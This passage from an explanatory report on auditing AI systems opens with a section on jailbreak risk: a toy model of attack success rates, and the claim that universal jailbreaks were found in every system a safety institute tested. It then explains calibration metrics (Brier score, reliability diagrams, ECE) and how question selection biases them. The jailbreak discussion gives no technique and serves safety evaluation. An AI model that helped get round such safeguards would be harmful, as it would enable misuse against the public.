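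Suppose 100 people a year start such a project with an unguarded model. Half give up after one month, with a 1% chance of having succeeded, and half after six months, with a 4% chance. That makes 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 expected successes a year. If safeguards slow everyone down so that six months' work has only a 1% chance of success and one month's has none, the total falls to 0.5. To find how much the AI system adds to the risk, the developer would subtract the successes expected without it. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but it shows how hours of testing could inform a release decision.

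### When one success is enough

Some people would say that none of this arithmetic matters for a catastrophic failure. If a model can help someone kill thousands of people, one reproducible jailbreak shows that the safeguard doesn't hold, even if the success rate is low. Discovering an attack may take a lot of work, but others can then copy it with almost no effort. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies distinguishes a model that says something toxic once from a universal jailbreak, which works like a recipe for repeatedly getting harmful, accurate information. A would-be attacker can also choose the weakest model available, so a good average across models offers no protection.

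The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, including the one that took seven hours, so all of them fail this rule. Someone who holds the strict view can still accept that result and conclude that developers shouldn't rely on safeguards to make such capabilities safe to release. The institute sees value in safeguards that only delay misuse, because the delay gives society time to prepare before dangerous uses become easy. It also cautions that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the information may be wrong or too hard for a novice to use.

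Much then depends on whether the developer can repair the safeguard before anyone causes the harm. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk took three months to cross the acceptable limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a developer who responded within one month would be in time. They concede that a month is too slow if an attacker needs only days, and that their argument is hard to make where a few requests are enough for great harm. A developer also cannot repair a model whose weights are already public. In these situations, there is a strong case for letting one successful attack decide the result.

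A successful attack has to be reproducible. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed the second time. Before treating a single alarming transcript as decisive, an auditor should therefore run the attack repeatedly, try it on similar requests, and compare the answers with those of an unguarded model.

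## Measuring calibration with the Brier score and reliability diagrams

A failure rate counts a wrong answer the same way whether the system gave it with 50% confidence or 99%. The difference matters to anyone who has to act on the answer, because low confidence is a reason to check. Suppose an auditor draws 1,000 answers at random from the use of a question-answering system and grades them without error. The system attached one of three confidence figures to each answer:

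| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 500 | 425 | 75 |
| 70% | 300 | 180 | 120 |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| All | 1,000 | 705 | 295 |

The failure rate is 29.5%. If a company's staff have time to check 500 answers and choose them at random, they would catch about 148 errors. If they instead check the 500 answers that the system gave with 70% or 50% confidence, they would catch 220, and 15% of the unchecked answers would be wrong. If a system failed just as often but was 99% confident in every answer, the staff couldn't use its confidence to decide which answers to check.

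The confidence figures can also mislead the company. Suppose it can tolerate one error in ten, so it uses every answer given with 90% confidence without checking it. It expects 50 errors among those 500 answers but gets 75. The rule would work if the system were calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities matched observed frequencies. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports average confidence of 88% and accuracy of 79% across 11 models. It notes that autonomous systems also need calibrated confidence to detect when they are too uncertain to act.

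### Where the confidence figure comes from

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) tested 27 ways to get a confidence figure from a language model. Four use confidence that the model states in words, 10 use token probabilities and 13 use agreement between repeated answers.

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask it for an answer and the probability that the answer is right. This works with any model, but *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the stated probabilities tend to be too high. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that they also depend on the wording of the prompt. Sometimes the model gives no usable probability. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), the software could read a stated confidence for only 3 of 50 hard mathematics problems. An auditor who drops the other 47 no longer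 has a representative sample, so the audit should report how many answers lacked a usable probability.

A model writes its answer one token at a time and assigns a probability to each. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, their product is 0.43 and their geometric mean, which doesn't penalise long answers, is 0.76. Both measure how likely the model was to produce that wording, not how likely the answer is to be right. In a variant called P(True), the auditor shows the model its own answer and reads the probability it assigns to the word "True". Outsiders may be unable to use either method, because companies don't always reveal token probabilities.

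To measure confidence by agreement, the auditor asks the model the same question several times. If eight of ten answers match, the confidence is 80%. This requires no access to the model's internals, but it multiplies the number of queries and needs a rule for deciding when two differently worded answers match. It also fails when a model repeats the same mistake. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) describes a remedy that compares answers from different models, since these often make different errors.

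Studies disagree about which method is best. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found one reason. They collected five open models' answers to four sets of questions, then measured each answer's token probabilities while changing only the text before it. The change raised average confidence from 15% to 73%. In eight of the 20 combinations of model and question set, it also reversed whether stated confidence or token probability was better calibrated. An auditor should therefore test the figure that users or software act on, obtain it with the prompt used in practice, and publish that prompt.

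### The Brier score

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted a way to score forecasts that forecasters could not exploit by hedging. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the score that now has his name:

**Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²**

The outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A perfect system scores 0, and one that is always certain and always wrong scores 1. In the example, a right answer with 90% confidence scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.9² = 0.81. Of the 500 answers at that level, 425 are right and 75 are wrong, so together they add 425 × 0.01 + 75 × 0.81 = 65. The 300 answers at 70% add 75 and the 200 at 50% add 50, so the Brier score is 190 ÷ 1,000 = 0.19.

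Older scores may use a different scale. Brier added the squared differences for "rain" and "no rain", so his version runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the modern value. His example of ten forecasts also scores 0.19, which is 0.095 on the modern scale.

To see why honest probabilities give the best score, suppose an answer has a probability *p* of being right and the system states *q*. The expected score is:

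***p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²**

If a system states probability *q* for an event whose true probability is *p*, its expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The stated figure affects only the second term, which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. If *p* is 70%, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while stating either 50% or 90% gives 0.25 and stating 100% gives 0.30.

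The Brier score squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome so that stating the true probability gives the best expected score. If it used the absolute difference instead, then for an event with a 70% chance of happening, stating 70% would give an expected score of 0.42 and stating 100% would give 0.30. Lower scores are better, so exaggerating would improve the expected score. Statisticians call a score strictly proper if only the true probability gives the best expected result. Developers can use such scores to train models to state calibrated confidence.

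The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is also strictly proper, but it penalizes extremely confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. A wrong answer given with 99% confidence has a Brier score of 0.98 and a logarithmic score of 4.6. At 99.99% confidence, the Brier score rises only to 0.9998, while the logarithmic score doubles to 9.2. An auditor who regards near-certain errors as especially dangerous may want to report both scores.

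### Three parts of the score

A Brier score of 0.19 doesn't show whether the system is badly calibrated or just faces hard questions. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy separated these effects by splitting the score into three parts. A short derivation of these parts starts from the formula for the expected score.

1. Take all the answers with the same stated confidence *P*, and call the share that are right *f*. Their average score is *f*(1 − *f*) + (*P* − *f*)², by the same algebra as before. For the answers at 70%, this is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.1² = 0.25.
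2. Average over the groups, giving each a weight *w* equal to its share of all answers. The Brier score is then the sum of *w*(*P* − *f*)² plus the sum of *w* × *f*(1 − *f*).
3. Call the overall share of right answers *b*, the base rate. Because the groups' values of *f* average out to *b*, the sum of *w* × *f*(1 − *f*) equals *b*(1 − *b*) minus the sum of *w*(*f* − *b*)².

The result is:

**Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty**

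Reliability is the sum of *w*(*P* − *f*)², resolution is the sum of *w*(*f* − *b*)², and uncertainty is *b*(1 − *b*). In the example, *b* is 0.705:

| Stated confidence, *P* | Share of answers, *w* | Share right, *f* | *w*(*P* − *f*)² | *w*(*f* − *b*)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5 | 85% | 0.00125 | 0.0105 |
| 70% | 0.3 | 60% | 0.00300 | 0.0033 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 50% | 0 | 0.0084 |
| Total | 1 | 70.5% | 0.00425 | 0.0222 |

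Uncertainty is 0.705 × 0.295 = 0.2080. Before rounding, the three parts give 0.00425 − 0.022225 + 0.207975 = 0.19.

Despite its name, the reliability term measures miscalibration, so lower is better. Resolution measures how well the confidence figures separate answers that are likely to be right from those that are not, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on how often the system is right and is greatest when half of its answers are right.

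Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, shows that reliability and resolution are also differences between the scores of three sets of forecasts. The system's own figures score 0.19. Replacing 90% with 85% and 70% with 60%, so that every figure matched the observed frequency, would give a score of 0.18575. Stating the base rate of 70.5% for every answer would score 0.2080. Reliability is the system's score minus the corrected score, and resolution is the base-rate score minus the corrected score.

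Miscalibration therefore accounts for only about 2% of this system's Brier score. Low resolution is a bigger weakness. Resolution would equal uncertainty, 0.2080, if the figures perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones, and the system achieves about a tenth of that. The company can fix miscalibration by relabelling the figures, as long as the same pattern holds for new answers. Relabelling can't improve resolution, because the 500 answers at 90% would still include 425 right and 75 wrong ones.

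### Drawing the reliability diagram

A reliability diagram has stated confidence along the bottom and the observed share of right answers up the side. Perfect calibration lies on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The example has three points:

| Position along the bottom | Height | Distance from the diagonal | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | On it | 200 |
| 70% | 60% | 10 points below | 300 |
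| 90% | 85% | 5 points below | 500 |

Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The reliability term is the average squared vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers. Zhu and Ebert, two specialists in forecast verification, say it shows how far users can take the stated probabilities at face value. Resolution is the same weighted average, but with distances measured from a horizontal line at the base rate, here 70.5%. A diagram should also show the number of answers at each point, because a large gap based on a few answers means little.

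Brier published an early table of this kind, based on 85 rain forecasts. Rain followed 7% of the forecasts below 20%, but only half of those at 80% or more. He suggested that the forecaster adjust the scale. He also warned that good agreement between stated and observed probabilities doesn't show how useful the forecasts are, since the most useful ones are usually close to 0% or 100%.

### Perfect calibration without information

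If the system gave every answer a confidence of 70.5%, it would be perfectly calibrated, because 70.5% of its answers are right. Its reliability term would be zero, and its diagram would have a single point on the diagonal. But its resolution would also be zero, so staff who could check only half of the answers would again have to choose them at random.

The Brier skill score measures improvement over this kind of uninformative forecast:

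**Brier skill score = 1 − (Brier score ÷ Brier score of the reference forecast)**

A perfect system has a skill score of 1, and one that only matches the reference scores 0. With the base rate as reference, the example gives 1 − 0.19/0.2080 = 0.086. Subtracting reliability from resolution and dividing by uncertainty gives the same figure, so skill is negative whenever miscalibration exceeds resolution.

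This can happen even to very good forecasters. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, examined 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, by the world-leading system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.266, while always stating the base rate would have scored 0.244, so their skill was about −9%. They still contained useful information, since correcting their calibration would have lowered the score to 0.200. That score is a best case because the correction was derived from the same 92 days.

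The skill score is also helpful when failures are rare. A system that is right 99.9% of the time and always states 100% confidence has a Brier score of 0.001, which looks excellent. But its skill score is slightly below zero, because it is just as confident when it is wrong as when it is right.

Siegert cautions that the overall base rate is often too easy a reference. Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 questions were about history, with 480 right answers, and 400 were about mathematics, with 225. A reference that assigned 80% to every history answer and 56.25% to every mathematics answer would score 0.1944. The system's skill falls from 8.6% against the overall base rate to 2.3% against this reference. Knowing only how often the system is right in each subject would give the company about three-quarters of the improvement in the Brier score that the confidence figures provide.

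### The choice of bins

The example is convenient because the system uses only three confidence figures. Token probabilities can take any value between 0 and 1, so each may occur only once. Auditors usually sort them into bins, such as 80% to 90%, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers in that bin that are correct.

Wide bins can hide miscalibration. Suppose a system gives 100 answers at 60% confidence, of which 80 are right, and 100 at 80%, of which 60 are right. Both groups are off by 20 percentage points, so the reliability term is 0.04. If one bin holds both groups, average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, and the reliability term is zero.

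Small changes in the number of bins can matter too. Dimitriadis and colleagues got drastically different diagrams for another set of forecasts at Niamey when they used nine, ten and 11 bins. Siegert calculated the reliability term for 27 forecasts of whether a European summer would be warmer than the last, and got 0.022 with five bins but 0.010 with a smooth curve fitted by logistic regression.

Binning also replaces each stated probability with the average for its bin, so the three parts no longer add up exactly to the original Brier score. Siegert's approach avoids this by calculating each part as a difference between scores.

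The choice of bins is less of a problem for stated confidence because models tend to round it. In one test by Michael and colleagues, 91% of the figures from ordinary chat models were rounded, compared with 61% of those from reasoning models. The choice of bins may also matter less than how the auditor obtains the figures. When Kim and Kang compared stated confidence with token probabilities, changing how they calculated calibration error moved the gap between the two by 0.005 to 0.027, while changing the text before the answer moved it by 0.287.

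### Gaps that arise by chance

Even a perfectly calibrated system will rarely get exactly 450 of 500 answers right at 90% confidence. The reliability term squares every gap between confidence and accuracy, so chance gaps in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. Ferro and Fricker (2012) show in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score* that the standard calculation overestimates the reliability term, underestimates uncertainty, and can overestimate or underestimate resolution.

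For a calibrated system, the expected value of the reliability term is the sum of *P*(1 − *P*) over the confidence levels, divided by the total number of answers. In the example, that is (0.09 + 0.21 + 0.25) ÷ 1,000 = 0.00055, well below the measured 0.00425. With only 100 answers it would be 0.0055, so a calibrated system would typically look worse than this one. Narrower bins increase this bias. Spreading the 1,000 answers over 100 confidence levels would add nearly 0.02 by chance alone.

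An auditor can use the observed frequencies to estimate how much of the reliability term is due to chance, then subtract that amount. In the example, this reduces the term from 0.00425 to about 0.0036. Ferro and Fricker propose corrections for all three components of the Brier score, but prove that no method can remove the bias completely. According to *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, the corrected estimates vary more from sample to sample, so a correction doesn't make up for having too few answers.

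To judge individual points on the diagram, an auditor can add consistency bars, which Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, introduced. These show how far a point could stray from the diagonal by chance if the stated probabilities were right. The auditor simulates many sets of outcomes from those probabilities and marks the range that contains, say, 95% of the results. For three fixed confidence levels, the usual margin of error gives almost the same bars:

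| Stated confidence | Observed | 95% bar with 1,000 answers | 95% bar with 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 87.4% to 92.6% | 81.7% to 98.3% |
| 70% | 60% | 64.8% to 75.2% | 53.6% to 86.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 43.1% to 56.9% | 28.1% to 71.9% |

With 1,000 answers, the points at 90% and 70% are outside their bars, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the overconfidence. With 100 answers and the same percentages, all three points would be inside their bars, but the sample would be too small to tell whether the system was calibrated.

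Dimitriadis and colleagues distinguish these bars from confidence bands, which are drawn around the observed frequencies instead of the diagonal. For the answers at 90%, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 82% to 88%, so the system is probably overconfident by 2 to 8 percentage points. An auditor needs a narrow interval of this kind to claim that a system is well calibrated.

Both kinds of bar usually assume that the answers are independent. With the design effect of 2.8 from the earlier example of ten conversations per user, the bars would be about 1.7 times as wide, and the points at 90% and 70% would be only just outside them.

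### Diagrams without bins

Dimitriadis and colleagues' method, CORP, uses the data to determine the bins. It assumes that answers with higher stated confidence are at least as likely to be right as those with lower confidence. It starts with one group for each stated confidence level, in ascending order. Whenever a group has a lower share of right answers than the one before it, CORP merges the two, and it repeats this until the share no longer falls from one group to the next.

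Suppose the 300 answers at 70% were really 150 at 68%, with 96 correct, and 150 at 72%, with 84 correct. The share of correct answers would fall from 64% to 56% as confidence rose. CORP would merge the two groups into one with 180 correct out of 300, or 60%. The diagram would then show a flat line at 60% between 68% and 72% confidence.

With CORP, the auditor has no bins to choose, so two people with the same data will get the same diagram. The three parts combine exactly to give the Brier score, and neither miscalibration nor resolution can be negative. In the original example, the share of correct answers already rises with confidence, from 50% to 60% to 85%, so CORP gives the same values as Murphy's formula.

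CORP still needs consistency bars, because even a calibrated system will show some miscalibration by chance. CORP also assumes that accuracy never falls as stated confidence rises, which may be wrong for some language models. If a model states 100% mostly when it repeats popular misconceptions, those answers could be less accurate than its answers at 95%. CORP would merge the two groups and hide this, so an auditor should also check the accuracy at each confidence level before merging, when there are enough answers at each level.

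### Expected calibration error

Machine-learning researchers more often report expected calibration error (ECE), which uses the same gaps as the reliability term but doesn't square them:

**ECE = sum of *w* × |*P* − *f*|**

With bins, *P* is the average confidence in each bin. In the example, ECE is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.055. This is easier to interpret than the reliability term of 0.00425 because it means stated confidence is off by 5.5 percentage points on average. The reliability term gives more weight to large gaps. If one of ten equal-sized groups is off by 50 points and the rest are perfectly calibrated, ECE is the same as if every group were off by 5 points, but the reliability term is ten times larger.

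ECE doesn't show the direction of the errors, so Michael and colleagues also report overconfidence, the average stated confidence minus the share of right answers. In the example, overconfidence is 76% − 70.5% = 5.5 points, which equals ECE because no group is underconfident. If 140 of the 200 answers given at 50% confidence had been right instead of 100, overconfidence would fall to 1.5 points while ECE rose to 9.5 points.

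Chance inflates ECE, as it does the reliability term. A perfectly calibrated system with the same mix of confidence figures would average an ECE of about 0.017 in samples of 1,000 answers and 0.054 in samples of 100. An ECE of 0.055 is therefore good evidence of miscalibration in the larger sample and almost none in the smaller one.

A low ECE does not show that the confidence figures are useful. A system that always states its base rate has an ECE of zero, and a developer could achieve that score without making the system better at identifying its own errors. An auditor who reports ECE should also report resolution or the Brier skill score.

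Differences in accuracy complicate the comparison of two models' calibration, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*. If two models state 90% for every answer and one is right 80% of the time and the other 60%, their ECEs are 0.10 and 0.30 and their Brier scores 0.17 and 0.33. Yang and colleagues consider such comparisons unfair because the models assign confidence in the same way. But the difference matters to users who take the 90% at face value, since they will be wrong more often with the less accurate model. Both models have a resolution of zero, so the more accurate model's confidence scores are no better at separating its correct answers from its mistakes.

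## How selected questions distort accuracy and calibration

The system that gave 1,000 answers at three confidence levels was only slightly overconfident. Suppose a critic compiles a collection from those answers, keeping every wrong one but only one right one in five:

| Stated confidence | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Share right in the collection | True share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
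| 90% | 85 | 75 | 53% | 85% |
| 70% | 36 | 120 | 23% | 60% |
| 50% | 20 | 100 | 17% | 50% |
| All | 141 | 295 | 32% | 70.5% |

The system hasn't changed, but its accuracy seems to have fallen from 70.5% to 32%. The reliability term, which measures miscalibration, has risen from 0.004 to about 0.159, and the Brier score from 0.19 to 0.35. Answers at 50% confidence, which were perfectly calibrated, now look overconfident by 33 percentage points. Even a perfectly calibrated system would look overconfident in this collection, because only 64% of its answers at 90% confidence would be right.

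A developer can create the opposite impression by keeping every right answer but only one in five wrong answers. The three groups then look 97%, 88% and 83% right, so the system seems underconfident at every confidence level.

Because the critic is known to have kept a fifth of the right answers, an auditor can undo the selection by multiplying the odds of a right answer by five. At 90% confidence, 85 right and 75 wrong become 425 right and 75 wrong, or 85% accuracy, and the other two groups return to 60% and 50%. Using the same multiplier for every group works only if the critic kept the same fraction at every confidence level. People who post screenshots probably prefer confident mistakes to hesitant ones, so a real gallery would need a different correction at each level, and nobody knows what those corrections should be.

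A collection made this way gives a false picture of calibration, but it can still show how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If an auditor picks one right answer and one wrong answer at random from all 1,000, the right one has the higher confidence 54% of the time, the wrong one does 16% of the time, and they tie 30% of the time. The collection gives the same percentages because the critic selected answers based only on whether they were right.

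Retraining a system to fit the collection can make it worse. If the developer retrains the system to state 53%, 23% and 17% instead of 90%, 70% and 50%, it becomes perfectly calibrated on the collection. On all 1,000 answers, however, its reliability term is 0.114, about 27 times as high as before, and its Brier score is 0.30, worse than the 0.21 it would get by stating the base rate every time.

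### The forecaster's dilemma

Forecasters face a similar pressure when people check their work only after something extreme has happened, because always predicting disaster then becomes a good strategy. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) cites the 2009 earthquake that killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy. Prosecutors put a group of seismologists on trial for not warning the public, and in 2012 a court sentenced six scientists and a government official to six years in prison each. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

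Lerch and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulation of 10,000 cases. Each outcome was the sum of a predictable part and luck, and luck accounted for two-thirds of the variance. Outcomes averaged zero, and about 5% were above 1.64. Three forecasters each gave a single number for every case. The perfect forecaster knew the predictable part and stated it. The unconditional forecaster always said zero. The extremist knew the predictable part but added 2.5 to it every time.

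| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the extreme cases. An outcome usually reaches the top 5% because its predictable part is fairly high and it also gets lucky. These outcomes average about 2.1, but only a third of that is predictable, so the perfect forecaster's predictions are too low by about 1.4. The extremist adds 2.5 to those predictions, which makes them too high by about 1.1, a smaller error. The perfect forecaster could have done better on these cases only by knowing in advance which ones would be lucky.

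Scoring only extreme cases can also misrank forecasters who state probabilities. On all cases, the perfect forecaster had a logarithmic score of 1.22 and the extremist 5.90, where lower is better. On the extreme cases alone, the extremist scored better, with 1.88 against 2.30. The ranking on extreme cases was correct when luck played only a small part in the outcomes, so the problem is worst when outcomes are hardest to predict.

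An auditor can test calibration by grouping cases by forecast, but not by outcome. If forecasts are calibrated, the outcomes that follow any given forecast match it on average, but the forecasts that precede a given outcome may not. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, explains this with a supermarket that forecasts the average sales of each product. Every product that sold nothing on a given day had too high a forecast, since expected sales are always above zero. A manager who checks the best-sellers will mostly find forecasts that were too low. But if the forecasts are calibrated, the products with a forecast of ten sold ten on average.

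Critics group answers by outcome when they report how confident a system was in its wrong answers, and this can make even a well-calibrated system look overconfident. In the running example, average confidence in the 295 wrong answers was 68%. If the system had stated the true frequencies of 85%, 60% and 50%, the average would still have been 63%.

Multiplying an ordinary score by a weight that depends on the outcome is an unsound way to give some cases more weight than others, though sound ways exist. Forecasters then get the best expected score by multiplying the true probabilities by the same weights and rescaling them to add up to one. If wrong answers have a weight of 1 and right answers 0.2, the best confidence to state for an answer with an 85% chance of being right is (0.2 × 0.85) ÷ (0.2 × 0.85 + 0.15), or 53%, the same figure that the critic's collection gave.

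A weighted proper score instead puts the weight on part of the forecast. One version computes a Brier score for the forecaster's probability that the outcome will exceed each of many thresholds, then adds up the scores for the thresholds that matter, such as those above 1.64. Every case counts, so someone who predicts an extreme on an ordinary day is penalized for the false alarm. In the simulation, the perfect forecaster scored 0.018 by this measure and the extremist 0.575. Weighted scores may not be worth the extra effort, though, because in several of Lerch and colleagues' experiments, ordinary scores on all the cases were generally at least as good at identifying the better forecaster.

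*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) suggests a score for question-answering systems that penalises errors heavily without selecting for them. A right answer earns one point, declining to answer earns none, and a wrong answer loses a fixed number of points. If a wrong answer loses nine points, answering improves a system's score on average only when it has more than a 90% chance of being right. An auditor who worries most about confident errors can use a score like this on a representative sample.

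### The dispute over human overconfidence

Psychologists argued about selected questions long before anyone tested language models. By 1991 they had 15 years of experiments in which people answered general-knowledge questions, said how sure they were, and were right less often than their confidence implied. Many researchers concluded that people naturally overestimate their knowledge.

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, attributed overconfidence on quizzes to how the questions are selected. People often answer by using a clue that is usually reliable. A German who doesn't know the populations of two cities might choose the one with a team in the top football league, which was right for 91% of the West German pairs where only one city had such a team. Quiz writers like questions where the usual clues fail. Almost everyone thinks New York is farther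 north than Rome, which is wrong, and quizzes are more likely to include that pair than Berlin and Rome. People whose confidence matches their accuracy across most pairs of cities will therefore be overconfident on the quiz.

To test this, the researchers gave 80 students at the University of Konstanz two sets of questions. The selected set was 50 trivia questions from an earlier study. For the representative set, they drew 25 cities at random from the 65 in West Germany with more than 100,000 inhabitants and asked which city was larger in each of the 300 possible pairs. They later repeated the experiment with 97 new students and 21 cities.

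| Experiment and question set | Mean confidence | Right answers | Overconfidence, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 50 trivia questions | 66.7% | 52.9% | 13.8 |
| First, 300 random city pairs | 70.8% | 71.7% | −0.9 |
| Second, 50 trivia questions | 71.6% | 56.2% | 15.4 |
| Second, 210 random city pairs | 78.1% | 75.3% | 2.8 |

Overconfidence almost vanished with random questions. The students still weren't perfectly calibrated on the cities. They were underconfident when they felt unsure and overconfident when they felt sure, but these errors cancelled out. When they said they were 100% confident, they were right 90.8% of the time on the cities and 72.4% on the trivia. Changing the questions reduced overconfidence far more than the usual remedies did. In the first experiment, the researchers warned half the students about overconfidence, which made no difference. They also offered half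 the students a prize of 20 marks or a bottle of champagne for the best performance, which raised confidence slightly but not accuracy.

Griffin and Tversky replied in 1992 that the random city questions were also easier. The students got 72% of them right, compared with 53% of the trivia questions. Psychologists already knew that overconfidence grows with difficulty, a pattern called the hard–easy effect, so difficulty alone might explain the result.

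Gigerenzer and colleagues had compared city questions with trivia at equal difficulty by picking 50 city questions that students got right as often as the trivia. Overconfidence returned, which shows that the subject of the questions wasn't causing it. But choosing questions by how many students got them wrong is itself selection by outcome, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of selection from the effect of difficulty.

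*Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) reviewed 95 sets of results from selected questions and 35 from representative ones. Mean confidence was 73% for both kinds. People got 64% of the selected questions and 72% of the representative ones right, so they were overconfident by nine points and one point respectively. When the comparison was limited to hard sets with the same accuracy, 65% on average, overconfidence was ten points for selected questions and five for representative ones.

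Both sides were therefore partly right. Selection doubled overconfidence at equal difficulty, but some overconfidence remained on hard questions that nobody had selected for being misleading. The evidence is limited because the matched comparison included only 12 representative sets and the studies differed in many other ways. Juslin and colleagues were also among the leading supporters of the view that selected questions cause much of the overconfidence.

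Juslin and colleagues argued that much of the hard–easy effect comes from how researchers measure it. If a set happens to contain several questions that people get wrong by bad luck, its accuracy falls and its overconfidence rises by the same amount, so harder sets look more overconfident even if nobody's confidence is biased. An auditor can avoid this by splitting each set in two, using one half to measure difficulty and the other to measure overconfidence. The confidence scale in these studies also contributes to the effect because it ran from 50% to 100%, so a group that was right half the time could only be calibrated or overconfident. After correcting some of their own data for both problems, they found that the effect shrank by about two-thirds and was no longer statistically significant.

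### Models on hard and easy questions

Language models show a hard–easy effect too. The 11 models that Michael and colleagues tested were overconfident by nine points on average, but the gap varied with the questions. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right. All but the smallest model were underconfident on school science and reading comprehension questions, which were easy for them.

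The average gap therefore depends on the mix of questions. One set consisted of ready-made answers, about half of them deliberately false, and the models had to say how likely each was to be right. More science questions and fewer false answers would have made the same models look better calibrated. Michael and colleagues also dropped every question to which any model gave an unusable response, which left only 86 of the 230 logic puzzles. If the models gave unusable responses mostly to hard puzzles, the remaining puzzles are easier than the full set.

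The LifeEval task varies difficulty without selecting questions by outcome. A model is given a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the true probability for each guess. For the one-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. The measurement problem that Juslin and colleagues described can't explain this shift from overconfidence to underconfidence, because each question's difficulty is calculated from the life tables rather than from the models' answers.

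Michael and colleagues attribute the effect to confidence being a noisy signal that responds less to difficulty than accuracy does. For each 10-point fall in the best achievable probability, overconfidence rose by about 7 points in ordinary chat models but by less than 2 in reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. All 11 models date from 2024 and 2025.

More recent evidence suggests the problem remains, at least in small reasoning models. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained the model Qwen3-8B with a reward for calibrated confidence and tested it on two sets of mathematics problems. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder set, but mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. They attribute this to how rarely the model stated low confidence before training, which left few such answers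 to reward. Qwen3-8B and two other small models had stated confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers. The training worked better when the researchers first taught the model to use the whole range of confidence.

If a model's confidence barely changes with difficulty, a test author can produce almost any amount of overconfidence by choosing harder or easier questions. A calibration figure is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the questions used.

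### Three tests built from questions that models failed

Many tests of AI systems go further and choose questions because models got them wrong. Authors have a good reason for this, since a test on which every model scores 99% can't show which is better. Three well-known tests applied the filter in different ways:

| | SimpleQA | Humanity's Last Exam | Humanity's First Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 2024 | 2025 | November 2026 |
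| Kind of question | Short factual questions | Expert-level academic questions | Tasks that people find easy |
| Number of questions | 4,326 | 2,500 | 544 |
| Filter | At least one of four answers from OpenAI models was wrong | The leading models tested could not answer correctly | At least one model in a panel failed at least one of four tries |

The effect depends on how strict the filter is. Suppose a filter keeps only the questions that a model gets wrong at least once in four tries. It keeps 94% of the questions that the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly on each try, 34% of those with a 90% chance, and only 4% of those with a 99% chance. The resulting test contains far fewer easy questions than the original pool.

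A filter like this can make a perfectly calibrated model look badly overconfident. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on each of 1,000 questions. It always gets 800 of them right and has an even chance on the other 200, so it is right 90% of the time. The filter removes all 800 and keeps about 188 of the 200. When the model answers those 188 again, it still states 90% confidence but is right half the time. If it instead stated 100% for the first group and 50% for the second, it would still look calibrated after filtering, because its confidence would match its accuracy on each group. Overconfidence on a filtered test therefore reflects both a real weakness, the model's failure to recognise hard questions, and the choice to include so many of them.

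Most of the answers used to filter SimpleQA's questions came from versions of GPT-4. Wei and colleagues report that GPT-4o then answered 38.2% of the questions correctly. They worried that the test might be hard only for OpenAI's models, so they also tried Anthropic's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right but declined to answer 35% of the questions, while GPT-4o declined 1%. Every model whose stated confidence they measured was overconfident. These results show how 2024 models behaved on questions that similar models tended to get wrong, and are weak evidence of their calibration on ordinary factual questions. The same caution applies to the test of Google's AI Overviews that used these questions.

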